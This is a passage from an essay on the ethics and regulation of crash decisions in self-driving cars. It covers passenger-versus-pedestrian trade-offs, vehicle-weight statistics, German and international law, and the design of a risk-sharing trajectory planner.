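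A car has more information about its passenger than about anyone else. The Science Focus article *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* points out that self-driving cars cannot reliably distinguish children from adults or detect whether another vehicle is empty. A car that hit a wall to avoid an empty van could kill its passenger without saving anyone. A pedestrian the car avoids might have jumped clear anyway, or might step back in front of the next car.

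The life-saving objective can take all of this into account, however. Suppose the car can either brake in its lane or swerve into a barrier. It should swerve if

n × r × (q − q′) > p

where n is the number of people who seem to be ahead, r is the probability that they are really there, q is each person's chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, and q′ is the same chance if it swerves, including anything that happens to them afterwards. The extra chance that the passenger dies is p. The table works through three cases with invented numbers, each with one apparent pedestrian and a p of 0.10.

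| Case | r | q | q′ | Expected lives saved outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a pedestrian | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 | Swerve |
| Probably a false detection | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Stay in lane |
| Pedestrian still in danger after the swerve | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.098 | Stay in lane |

Von Hugo's argument works in the last two rows, but the doubt has to be large before it changes the answer. With the other numbers as in the first row, the car should swerve if the estimated chance that someone is there is at least about 22%. There is very little doubt in the standard dilemma, where the pedestrian is a few metres ahead in plain view and the car cannot stop.

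The passenger's death is usually less certain than the pedestrian's, because the passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a car body designed to absorb the impact. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024), a decision by the US road-safety regulator, about 53 in every 1,000 crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian kill the pedestrian, while about 2.6 in every 1,000 crashes between vehicles kill anyone. The comparison is rough, since it mixes all speeds and does not cover crashes into barriers. Still, a twentyfold gap makes it hard to argue that the passenger is generally the one whose survival depends on the car's choice.

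One could read von Hugo as making a stronger claim, that a life the car is sure to save should count for more than several it will probably save. A car that followed this rule strictly would save one passenger for certain rather than take a 90% chance of saving five pedestrians, even though taking that chance would save 4.5 lives on average.

The best defence of such a rule is that the probabilities are unreliable, but that uncertainty applies to the passenger too. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) notes that each prediction a car makes about the people around it has its own error rate, and that there may be no reliable model for the risk of death. A car that cannot estimate whether a pedestrian will survive an impact at 50 km/h can hardly be certain what hitting a barrier, or swerving away from one, will do to its passenger. Because both outcomes are uncertain, the car has to compare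 the risks, and the passenger gets no automatic advantage.

### Customers, carriers and consent

Other arguments for passenger-first cars do not depend on probabilities. One is that a company owes its customers a special duty. The passenger has given up control of the car, and in return the company has taken charge of the passenger's safety, much as a mountain guide does for a climbing party.

Such relationships create obligations, but the obligations have limits. A bodyguard may watch one client all day and ignore everyone else in the street, but may not pull a passer-by into the path of a bullet. Similarly, a carmaker may spend far more on airbags than on protecting pedestrians, since airbags do pedestrians no harm. A car that swerves at a bystander to spare its passenger exceeds those limits. A car that stays in its lane and hits a pedestrian rather than swerving into a wall is a harder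 case. A special duty seems to have some force there, though less than it has for the bodyguard, because the company's own car endangers the pedestrian, while the bodyguard did not fire the gun.

In some places the law gives paying riders a version of this special claim. California's civil code requires carriers of paying passengers, such as bus and railway companies, to use the utmost care in keeping those passengers safe. This is a stricter standard than the reasonable care that drivers owe to other people on the road. New York's highest court abandoned a stricter standard for carriers in 1998 and now requires reasonable care of them.

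If courts treat robotaxi companies as common carriers, a company in a place like California could face a stricter test when it injures a rider than when it injures a pedestrian. The stricter test would give the company a financial reason to favour riders, but it is much less clear that it would permit the company to do so, because a high duty to one person does not cancel the ordinary duty to another. A bus driver who ran over a pedestrian to spare the passengers a jolt could not use the duty of utmost care towards them as a defence. The doctrine also does not help the owner of a private car, who is not a paying passenger of the manufacturer.

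The argument from consent is that hardly anyone would knowingly get into a car that might sacrifice them, so a manufacturer that builds one without telling its customers deceives them about something they care about a great deal. Telling them would solve that problem. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* recounts a half-joking proposal to build a Toyota Altruist and a Toyota Egoist and let customers choose. But Egoist buyers would impose extra danger on strangers who have no say, whereas Altruist buyers would accept it for themselves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Self-driving Mercedes will be programmed to sacrifice pedestrians to save its passenger(s)* (2016) says that anyone who buys such a Mercedes should know they are making a moral choice.

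Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to the risk that autonomous vehicles pose to them, and they don't get a ride in return. In *Driverless Cars and the Trolley Problem*, Adams complains that researchers rarely ask for their views.

It can also be argued that passengers should bear more of the danger than other people, because they bring a heavy machine onto the road and get the benefit of the journey. A car of 1,800 kg travelling at 50 km/h has about 2,200 times the kinetic energy of an 80 kg person walking across its path, so almost all the energy that could kill the passenger or the pedestrian comes from the car. An objective function could reflect this argument by giving a passenger a weight below 1.

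The argument is persuasive for an owner who chose the car and its speed. It is weaker for a robotaxi rider, who chose neither, and it fails for a child in the back seat. Equal weights look easier to defend, because a car cannot easily distinguish these passengers, and giving them all a low weight would often penalise people who had no part in creating the danger.

CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, warns that buyers look at how their risk in a crash compares with other people's and overlook how rarely crashes might happen. It suggests that self-driving cars might have a tenth as many accidents as human-driven ones. If so, passengers could be far safer than before, even in a car that gave their lives no more weight than anyone else's when it had to choose whom to protect.

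### Bull bars

All these arguments concern a single crash with identifiable victims. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, look instead at small design choices that shift deaths from one group to another. Some owners, for example, fit a bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in collisions, such as those with large animals. The bar also makes the front harder, which is worse for any pedestrian the vehicle hits. Nobody can prove after a single accident that the pedestrian would have lived without the bar, and the extra deaths show up only in statistics covering thousands of accidents.

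Self-driving software can have the same effect without any emergency. Suppose a car often passes between a cyclist and a lorry. To use invented numbers, a billion such passes will kill 6 passengers and 10 cyclists if the car keeps to the middle of the gap, and 3 passengers and 15 cyclists if it keeps 20 centimetres further from the lorry. The second position saves three passengers but kills five more cyclists, so it makes sense only if a passenger counts for more than about 1.67 times as much as a cyclist. An engineer might choose it because test riders felt nervous beside lorries, and never think of it as a passenger-first rule.

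By this standard, Daimler's assurance that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants is hard to accept, as it would be from any other carmaker. Deciding how heavy a car is, or how tall and stiff its front is, already shifts some danger from one group to another.

### Lives saved inside heavy vehicles and lost outside

Vehicle weight is the best-studied example. FlowingData reproduces figures from The Economist on deaths in two-vehicle crashes in the United States. The last column of the table is the sum of the other two.

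| Vehicle | Deaths in that vehicle per 10,000 crashes | Deaths in the other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest 1% (about 2,300 lb, or 1,040 kg) | 15.8 | 2.6 | 18.4 |
| Middle of the range (3,500 lb, or 1,590 kg) | 6.6 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| Heaviest 1% (6,800 lb, or 3,080 kg) | 4.1 | 37.0 | 41.1 |

Moving from a middling vehicle to one of the heaviest saves 2.5 lives inside it per 10,000 crashes but leads to 31.3 more deaths in the vehicles it hits, or about 12.5 deaths for each life saved. KQED's *In Transit* quotes The Economist's ratio of more than a dozen to one. A buyer who chose the heaviest vehicle purely for safety would have to value the people in it more than 12 times as highly as the people in other cars. Moving from the lightest vehicles to the middle of the range saves 9.2 lives inside and leads to 3.1 more deaths outside, so someone trying to save the most lives would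 make that move too.

Averages like these could partly reflect who drives heavy vehicles, since big trucks would look deadlier than they are if reckless drivers preferred them. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, tested for this with police records of crashes in eight US states, using identification numbers to look up each vehicle's weight. For a struck vehicle of a given weight, an extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) in the vehicle that hit it raised the probability of a death inside the struck vehicle by 47%. They then looked at crashes between two vehicles of equal weight, where reckless drivers of heavy vehicles should still have caused more deaths, and found no such pattern. The published version, *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014), puts the increase at 40% to 50%.

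*On The Safety Of Large Vehicles* (The Truth About Cars, 2011) describes an example in which a driver chooses a 3,600-pound car over a 3,000-pound one. The choice adds 0.00027 expected deaths, or roughly one for every 3,700 owners who make it. An owner whose choice caused an extra death would have no way of knowing it.

Earlier research on light trucks, which include pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), reached a similar conclusion. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for every million light trucks that replaced cars, 34 to 93 more people outside the trucks would die each year. In an earlier version of the paper, White estimated that the harm to others was two and a half times the benefit to the trucks' occupants.

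More recent figures show that the trade-off has changed. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, examined crashes between two vehicles that were one to four years old. Among cars lighter than the 4,000-pound vehicle average, each extra 500 pounds went with 17 fewer driver deaths per million vehicles a year, and at most one more death among drivers of the cars they hit. Among pickups heavier than the average, each extra 500 pounds went with at most one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more among drivers of other cars. For cars and SUVs above the average, extra weight did not give their own drivers any more protection.

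Some of the danger could be avoided without making passengers less safe. Older SUVs rode up over the bonnets of smaller cars because the parts of the two vehicles that absorb a crash were at different heights. From 2009, carmakers changed the fronts of SUVs and pickups so that these parts lined up. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car, but in 2017–22 they were 20% more likely. For pickups, the risk fell from two and a half times that of a crash with another car to a little under twice. Stronger cars and new side airbags also contributed, but the change suggests that protecting people outside a vehicle does not always make its passengers less safe.

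None of these studies of two-vehicle crashes includes pedestrians. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London combined data on more than 680,000 collisions over 35 years. They found that a pedestrian or cyclist was 44% more likely to die when hit by an SUV or light truck than by a smaller passenger car. For children, the increase was 82%. According to UKROEd's *Report highlights SUV risks for pedestrians*, the researchers estimated that replacing every SUV with a car would cut pedestrian and cyclist deaths from car crashes by 17% in the United States and 8% in Europe.

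Anderson and Auffhammer describe the result as an arms race, in which each buyer who chooses a heavier vehicle becomes safer but makes everyone else less safe. The passenger-first setting creates the same prisoner's dilemma, which car buyers have already faced for decades. Courts and insurers could in principle stop the arms race by making drivers pay for the deaths they cause, but drivers are liable only if negligent, and few could pay anyway. The US transport department valued a life at $5.8 million in 2008, while 44 states required liability cover of $25,000 or less per injured person. A robotaxi company, however, has more money than most drivers and far more crashes in which a court could detect a pattern.

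### Whether crash ratings count pedestrians

Official ratings long rewarded carmakers mainly for protecting the people inside the car. The US New Car Assessment Program began in 1978 with information on frontal crashes. Between 2001 and 2021, yearly US deaths among passenger vehicle occupants fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388. Other causes are possible, but this divergence is what one would expect if manufacturers improved what the government measured.

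The programme now also tests how well vehicles protect pedestrians. In the procedure that NHTSA adopted in November 2024, largely from its European counterpart, testers launch artificial heads and legs at the front of a vehicle to imitate a pedestrian struck from the side at 40 km/h. The head tests are worth 18 points, and the upper and lower leg tests are worth 9 each. A vehicle needs 21.6 of the 36 points, or 60%, to pass. Manufacturers submit their own results, which can come partly from simulations, and the agency checks a selection of vehicles.

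The tests were due to start with 2026 models, but NHTSA postponed them by a year after carmakers asked for more time, according to Insurance Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the standard.

Jalopnik's *9 Vehicles That Earn Excellent Occupant Safety Ratings But Remain Dangerous* says that the American ratings consider only crash-prevention technology when assessing the safety of people outside the vehicle. The new test has changed that, but the article's examples are still informative. The 2026 Tesla Cybertruck has five stars overall, but it weighs nearly 7,000 pounds and its front is about 45 inches (114 cm) high. Vehicles with fronts above 40 inches are about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping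 fronts.

The new test does not change those stars. Its result appears beside them as a pass or fail, and if a manufacturer chooses not to submit results, buyers are told so. NHTSA intends to replace the pass mark with a comparative score and eventually to include pedestrian safety in the overall rating. The ratings are separate from the safety standards that every new car must meet (Reuters, *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests*, 2026), so a car that fails the test can still be sold.

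Another set of tests checks whether a car brakes by itself for a pedestrian. The Model Y was the first to pass the government's version, and IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists an acceptable or good result in a similar test as a condition for the institute's awards. These come closest to testing a planner. But braking for a pedestrian on a clear road adds almost no risk for the passenger, and a car could pass all of these tests and still drive too close to cyclists in order to keep its passengers away from lorries.

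## Germany's rules: no trading of one life against another

Daimler said in 2016 that German law does not permit choosing one person over another, an idea from constitutional law. The best-known statement of that idea is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

### The hijacked airliner

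The law was section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. It followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in Frankfurt in which an armed man circled over the banking district in a small aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to fire on an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

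The life-saving objective clearly favors shooting down the plane in such a case. Suppose 100 innocent people are on board and 1,000 are in the building ahead. If the air force does nothing, 1,100 people die. If it fires over open country, 100 die, and they would have died a few minutes later anyway. The court rejected this argument for counting lives, even though it is hard to construct a stronger one.

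The court's reasoning rests on two articles of the German constitution, the Basic Law. Article 2 protects the right to life, which parliament can limit by statute. Article 1 protects human dignity, which no statute may violate, and the court interprets Article 1 to mean that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft cannot escape or influence what happens to them. The court held that if the state shot down the aircraft, it would use their deaths as a means of saving others and would decide whether they live without giving them a say.

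One argument for the law was that anyone who boards an aircraft consents to being shot down if hijackers seize it. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another argument was that the passengers are doomed anyway. The court replied that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and that nobody on the ground can be sure the passengers are doomed. Associations of pilots and cabin crew had told the court that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening on board, and that the situation can change within seconds. In Frankfurt, it took about half an hour to become clear that the man was confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demands had been met. The court accepted that the state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

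One objection is that the passengers' deaths are not a means to anything, because the air force's plan to destroy the aircraft would work just as well if no passengers were aboard. Many people see a difference between pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to stop it and diverting the trolley onto a track where someone happens to be standing, and shooting down the airliner is closer to diverting the trolley. The court's other point, that the state may not decide unilaterally whether innocent people live, does not depend on this distinction and is harder to dismiss.

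The court had no such objection to firing on an aircraft that carried only attackers. They could save themselves at any moment by giving up their plan, so the state would be holding them responsible for their own actions, not treating them as objects. In its reasoning on dignity, the court considered who had created the danger, not how many people were on either side. It still struck down all of Section 14(3), because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief.

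Any German law about whom a car should hit has to take account of the ruling, because the court also held that parliament may not pass a statute authorising the deliberate killing of innocent people. The cases still differ in that a carmaker is not the state, and a swerve might kill someone while a missile almost certainly will.

### The 2017 code

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) applied this thinking to cars. The federal transport minister appointed its members, who first met on 30 September 2016, shortly before the press reported von Hugo's remarks. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, led the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, Volkswagen's head of research and Daimler's board member for legal affairs. They drew up 20 rules, which had no legal force of their own.

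Rule 7 requires a car's software to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that the rule could go wrong, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, or if the damage cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could program it and it would usually prevent the most harm.

The commission did not think anyone could write a satisfactory program for choosing between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the commission says in rule 8 that engineers cannot readily turn it into general instructions beforehand.

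Rule 9 nevertheless forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or gender, so a German car could not favor the young, as visitors to the Moral Machine did. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

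### Fewer injuries without offsetting victims

These last three parts of rule 9 are hard to reconcile. A car programmed to reduce the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of two, which looks very much like offsetting victims.

The commission answers that engineers write the program before anyone knows who will be in a crash. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at the time it is written, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people nobody can identify in advance.

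The argument depends heavily on each person being equally likely to end up in any of the positions in a crash. Suppose a car must either stay on course and kill two people in the road or swerve and kill one on the pavement. Someone with the same chance of being any of the three has a 2/3 chance of dying if cars stay on course and a 1/3 chance if they swerve, and so has good reason to want cars that swerve. A newspaper seller who spends all day on the pavement doesn't have that reason, because in this kind of crash, programming cars to swerve raises the seller's chance of dying from 0 to 1. Many people in real traffic also face risks that differ from the average in ways anyone could predict.

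The timing argument also looks weaker once a crash is near. By then the planner is estimating the danger to particular people in particular places, even if it cannot identify them. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong "without exception". To keep this judgement from making the cars impossible to sell, it compared them to airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to minimise such risks.

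The rules are easiest to reconcile if they treat people already in danger differently from people who are safe. A car could then reduce the number of injuries among those in danger, but could not put a safe person at risk to rescue them. The commission leaned towards this view, and thought it reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people when several are already under immediate threat. Its members could not fully agree, however, and recommended further study.

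The commission's wording also leaves some doubt about who counts as "non-involved". Under the earlier definition, people are uninvolved if they are not already in danger, whereas the commission's phrase depends on whether they help to create the risks of traffic. A bystander on the pavement is uninvolved in both senses. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car is already in danger but creates hardly any risk for anyone else, so the commission's wording might protect that pedestrian from being sacrificed for a passenger.

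The commission also considered the passenger's claim. It described a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead, where the only way to avoid them is to drive over a cliff. A human driver can choose to do that, but if the software does it, a programmer has made the choice for the person in the car. The commission held that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to die for others. It seems, then, that neither the passenger nor a pedestrian may be sacrificed for the other. Braking in the lane satisfies this rule only if failing to swerve does not count as sacrificing the pedestrian.

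### What the law requires

In 2021, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow cars without a driver in approved operating areas. Section 1e requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system, and the official German text is in Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the government database's current version of an Act that dates from 1909. In translation, the system must:

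- be designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- take account of the importance of different legally protected interests if harm to one or another is unavoidable, with the protection of human life as the highest priority;
- give no further weight to personal characteristics if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The government explained these conditions in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). The government wanted to follow the Ethics Commission, cited rule 7, and gave age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It declined to regulate individual dilemmas because any list would have gaps. Section 1e omits the ban on offsetting victims, the allowance for reducing injuries, and the bar on sacrificing non-involved people. *How to Regulate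 Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the Act's treatment of such dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

The Act also covers less dramatic situations. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must enter a minimal-risk state, which means stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. In the bill, the aim of stopping was to make other road users and third parties as safe as possible. The current Act adds the vehicle's occupants. A car must also refuse a manoeuvre ordered by its remote human supervisor if it would endanger road users or uninvolved people.

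The Act does not mention any conflict between passengers and others, but the government regulated it a year later in an ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). If a car can escape a collision that threatens its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it must not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. This rule rejects the passenger-first objective and binds manufacturers who apply for German approval.

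The ordinance also requires the car to weigh the risks to everyone and everything affected and manoeuvre accordingly, which in effect requires some kind of objective function. When predicting what others will do, the car must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set values of this kind. If a car used the same figure for its following distance, the gap of about 41 metres in the earlier example would grow to about 49.

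### The brakes, the barrier and the pavement

In the earlier emergency, the car could brake towards two pedestrians, steer into a barrier or swerve onto a pavement where a bystander was standing. If the car is empty, German law requires it to hit the barrier, because that would damage only property and the law puts life first.

The rules are much less clear when the car has a passenger on board. Under the ordinance, a car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody inside or outside. Here braking cannot prevent the collision and both swerves put somebody's life at risk, so this duty does not require either swerve, although it does not expressly forbid them.

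Swerving onto the pavement is the hardest option to defend. It has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.30, but it moves the danger to the bystander, which the Ethics Commission ruled out. A manufacturer could argue that section 1e contains no such ban, that the number of people saved is not a personal characteristic, and that the Act requires a system designed to reduce harm. But the government wrote in the bill that any rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, and a German court would probably interpret section 1e in light of the 2006 ruling. A pure life-saving objective is therefore risky for a manufacturer in Germany.

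The car can still brake or steer into the barrier. If it uses a weighted sum, the ordinance, most naturally read, means that the passenger's weight may not exceed 1. The wording best fits a car that is about to be hit, perhaps by a lorry, and could escape onto a pavement, but it would be strange to use a different weight when the pedestrians are straight ahead. At a weight of 1, braking scores 0.61 and the barrier 0.40, so the car steers into the barrier. This raises the passenger's chance of dying from 0.01 to 0.40 for the sake of other people, which comes close to the duty of self-sacrifice that the commission refused to impose.

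A manufacturer could avoid this by programming the car to brake in its lane whenever every available swerve would endanger someone. Such a car does not compare the people involved, so it is hard to argue that it ranks pedestrians below its passenger. Yet in this emergency it does the same thing as a car that always put its passenger first. German law rejects passenger priority as a principle but seems to allow a neutral rule with the same result.

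The ordinance has no matching ban on ranking passengers below other people. A car that counted its passenger's safety half as much as a pedestrian's would comply with the sentence about occupants. It would be harder to reconcile with another requirement in the same annex, that the safety of road users, third parties and occupants must all have the highest priority. That requirement suggests that everyone's safety should count equally.

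Choosing to hit fewer people is easiest to justify when everyone is already in danger. Suppose three pedestrians are in the car's path, two on the left and one on the right, and the car can steer towards either side but cannot stop. Section 1e does not prevent it from steering towards the one, and most of the commission's reasoning about lives already under threat supports that choice. If the single pedestrian was safe until the car turned, the case is much closer to that of the bystander on the pavement.

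### Rules outside Germany

In 2026, the research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, described the country as a pioneer in automated driving legislation. Other authorities have approached the conflict between passengers and other people differently, and some have barely addressed it.

An expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* in 2020. The group focused on how a car distributes risk all the time, rather than prescribing what it should do in a dilemma crash. It considered a car's behaviour in a crash acceptable if it follows from a general distribution of risk that aims at safer roads and equality between categories of road user. No category, whether cyclists or passengers, should be in more danger than under a comparable standard of driving today, and a car may have to take extra care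 around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as others. These recommendations are not binding, though researchers have since built a planner on them. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is binding. It forbids ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside, which is nearly the same rule as in the German ordinance. Germany's Road Traffic Act accepts an approval under this regulation in place of a German one.

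In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must prepare. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without them. The Act does not rank passengers against anyone else. A car that shifted some danger from its passengers to cyclists might still meet both aims if it prevented enough crashes overall, unless the statement also limits the risk to each group. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

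UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Such a system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, and in an emergency it must minimise the risks to occupants and other road users. The regulation gives no rule for a conflict between the two groups. In practice it discourages swerving onto the pavement, since that avoids one collision by causing another. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

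In July 2025, an artificial intelligence subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee issued ethical guidelines for research and development in automated driving. They are advice to developers, not a condition for approving a car. They put human life and safety first, which would mean hitting a parked car rather than a person, as under Germany's rule 7. But that principle can't determine whether to protect a passenger or a pedestrian, because a human life is at risk either way.

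## Two planners that divide risk among road users

The expert group that advised the European Commission wanted cars to distribute risk fairly on every trip, but it left others to write the software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich designed to do this. For every trajectory, the planner estimates the risk to each road user it detects, then scores both the amount of risk and how the trajectory divides it. Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in 2023.

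Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, objected that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. They built a second planner that also estimates how dangerous the car is from the point of view of everyone around it. Both groups tested their planners in simulation.

### From trajectories to risks

The Munich planner starts from a route along the road and generates trajectories around it. It varies the car's speed and sideways distance from the route two seconds ahead, and joins the starting point to each end point with a smooth curve. It repeats this every tenth of a second.

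A neural network predicts where each of the other road users will be at every tenth of a second. The prediction is a bell curve spread over the ground, highest at the most likely position. The planner adds up the part of the curve that overlaps with the car's own planned position, which gives the probability p of a collision at that moment. It multiplies p by the estimated harm H and takes the highest result as the risk of the whole trajectory u for that road user:

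R(u) = max over t of p(u, t) × H(u, t)

Taking the highest value avoids counting one possible collision many times. If a car spends a second next to a cyclist, with a 1% chance of contact at each of ten steps, most of those chances refer to the same possible collision, so adding them up to 10% would exaggerate the danger. But taking the highest value understates the danger of longer exposure, because a car that stays beside the cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than one that passes in an instant.

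The probability covers only uncertainty about what other people will do. Geisslinger (2024) notes in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation on the same planner, that the planner ignores errors in detecting other road users and in locating the car itself. The bell curve also extends past the edge of the road into places where no car can drive, so the planner underestimates the probability of a collision on the road.

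### How much a collision would hurt

To estimate harm, the Munich group fitted a formula to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of road accidents. The formula starts from the sudden change in speed that a collision forces on a road user. For road user A, hit by road user B, this is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The harm is then

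H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

which rises from near 0 for a gentle bump to near 1 for a violent crash. The three constants come from the accident data, and c_area depends on whether the blow lands on the front, side or rear.

When an 1,800 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the collision changes the pedestrian's speed by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, ignoring the pedestrian's walking speed. The group also fitted the constants separately for people with and without a vehicle around them, and the same change in speed does more harm to those without. The model therefore assigns almost all the harm in such a crash to the pedestrian, before anyone makes a moral decision about whom to favour.

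H is the probability of an injury that doctors would grade 3 (serious) or higher on a six-point scale. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. A broken thigh bone and a death can both count as grade 3 or above, so a planner that minimises this kind of harm could choose one probable death over two probable broken thigh bones, which means it isn't quite following the life-saving objective.

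The accident data also made an impact on the driver's side look more harmful than the same impact on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's seat often isn't. The group corrected this bias by treating the two sides as equal, so that the planner would not favor hitting the passenger's side.

### A limit on risk

The planner next sorts its trajectories into four ranked classes. The lowest class contains trajectories that the car cannot physically drive, and the second contains those that lead to a collision if everyone moves as predicted. The third contains trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, R_max, and the top class contains the rest, which count as valid. The car follows the lowest-cost trajectory in the highest class that isn't empty, so it still has a trajectory to follow in an emergency, even if none is valid.

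Within the top class, the cost of a trajectory is

J = J_risk + J_mobility + J_comfort

so the car can still trade a little risk for time or a smoother ride. In the lower classes only J_risk counts.

Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming lorries. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the extra risk. With R_max at one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, although nobody has written a rule about overtaking or following distances. This worked with a planning horizon of two seconds, but with one second the planner could not assess the danger properly and might start to overtake before detecting it.

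The 2022 paper gives no value for R_max. Geisslinger and colleagues think society should decide how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility.

### Four costs

J_risk combines four principles. Geisslinger had proposed the first three in 2021, together with other researchers, and the 2022 paper added responsibility.

The first cost is total risk, divided by the number of road users n:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

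Everyone counts equally here, including the passenger, so this is the life-saving objective with serious injuries in place of deaths. Because the planner divides the total risk by n, a pedestrian in danger counts for less against the car's travel time when it detects eight more road users who are in no danger. Only the limit R_max, which doesn't depend on how many people are nearby, fully prevents this.

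The equality cost is the average gap between two people's risks, over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2)

A third cost puts the worst-off person first, an idea that comes from the philosopher John Rawls. It looks at the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the trajectory, however unlikely that harm is:

J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ

The exponent γ (at least 1) shrinks this number to keep it from outweighing the others, because H is usually far larger than a risk.

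The last cost, responsibility, works as a discount:

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

Each r lies between 0 and 1 and says how far that person is responsible for the danger. The whole formula is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The paper's preprint gives the last term as J_B. This is a misprint, because the first and last terms would then cancel and total risk would drop out of the formula. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R instead.

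Even with J_R in its place, the preprint's formula can give the car a better score for putting a responsible person in more danger. J_B is an average and J_R is a sum, so that person's risk has a combined weight of w_B(1/n − r) in the first and last terms. With five road users, the weight is negative for anyone whose r is above 0.2. In the dissertation, Geisslinger recognises this problem and divides J_R by n as well. The weight becomes w_B(1 − r)/n, which is always positive.

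The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out the area each road user could physically and legally reach, and if a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for it. The second is having room to avoid the crash, as the rear driver usually does in a rear-end collision. The third is the weight and speed of motor vehicles. Everyone in one gets a small r, however well it is driven, because hardly anyone would die on the roads without motor vehicles. The car's own passenger would therefore count for slightly less than a pedestrian, whereas the passenger-first objective counts the passenger for more.

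Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their safe distances so that a car never causes a crash. Geisslinger uses blame only to adjust the score, but blame is still hard to assign. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and a driver who swerves for no visible reason may be avoiding something the car's sensors cannot detect.

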